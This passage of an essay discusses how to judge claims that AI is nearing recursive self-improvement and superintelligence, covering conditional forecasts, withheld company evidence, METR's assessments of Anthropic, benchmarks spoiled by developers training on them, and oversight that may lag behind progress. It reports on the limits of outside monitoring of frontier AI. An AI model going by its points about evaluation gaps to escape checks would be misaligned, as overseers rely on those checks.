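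Anyone can turn a row into a commitment by writing down two numbers. Suppose that a woman gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance by 2040. She says that she would go up to 45 per cent if the pace doubled again by the end of 2028, and down to 12 per cent if it did not. These figures also determine how likely she must think the second doubling is:

(20 − 12) / (45 − 12) = 24 per cent

If she really thinks it is almost certain, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and it is better to find this out now than in 2029.

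### Secret evidence and spoiled tests

Companies hold much of the evidence that would answer these questions. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR got much more data from Anthropic than it had expected, but readers of the redacted assessment did not get the same data. McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it measured up against its policy. That would help, but outsiders need to check a company's account of itself. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

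Sceptics and advocates can partly avoid this problem by choosing measures that companies are willing to publish. *AI #196*, a November newsletter by Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI has released figures on how well its successive models predict text and has asked other companies to do the same. If they do, outsiders could compare the pace of progress at several companies. The figures would not show how good a model is at research, because nobody has established a fixed relation between skill at predicting text and skill at research.

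Tests also become less informative once developers train for them. To prevent this in the Einstein Test, the committee keeps the discovery secret until the developers have fixed their method. But the number of great discoveries in physics is limited, and after a few rounds developers would know roughly what the committee was likely to choose. Developers cannot train on the answers to unsolved problems, but a failure on one is hard to interpret, because the problem may have no solution that anybody could find.

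The most decisive evidence may also come too late to be useful. Benrimoh and colleagues warn that, without agreed milestones, people may not know that an AI can become superintelligent until it has. Anthropic similarly warned investors about its own research, writing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Scores lag behind research because developers have to finish a model before anyone can test it.

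Outside assessments add a further delay. METR's took 11 weeks, but in the extrapolation that leads to superintelligence within a year, one of the later steps lasts only six weeks and would end before such an assessment was finished. Anthropic's threshold counts expected progress as well as observed progress, which can give an earlier warning. But outsiders then have to judge a forecast before there are results to compare it with.
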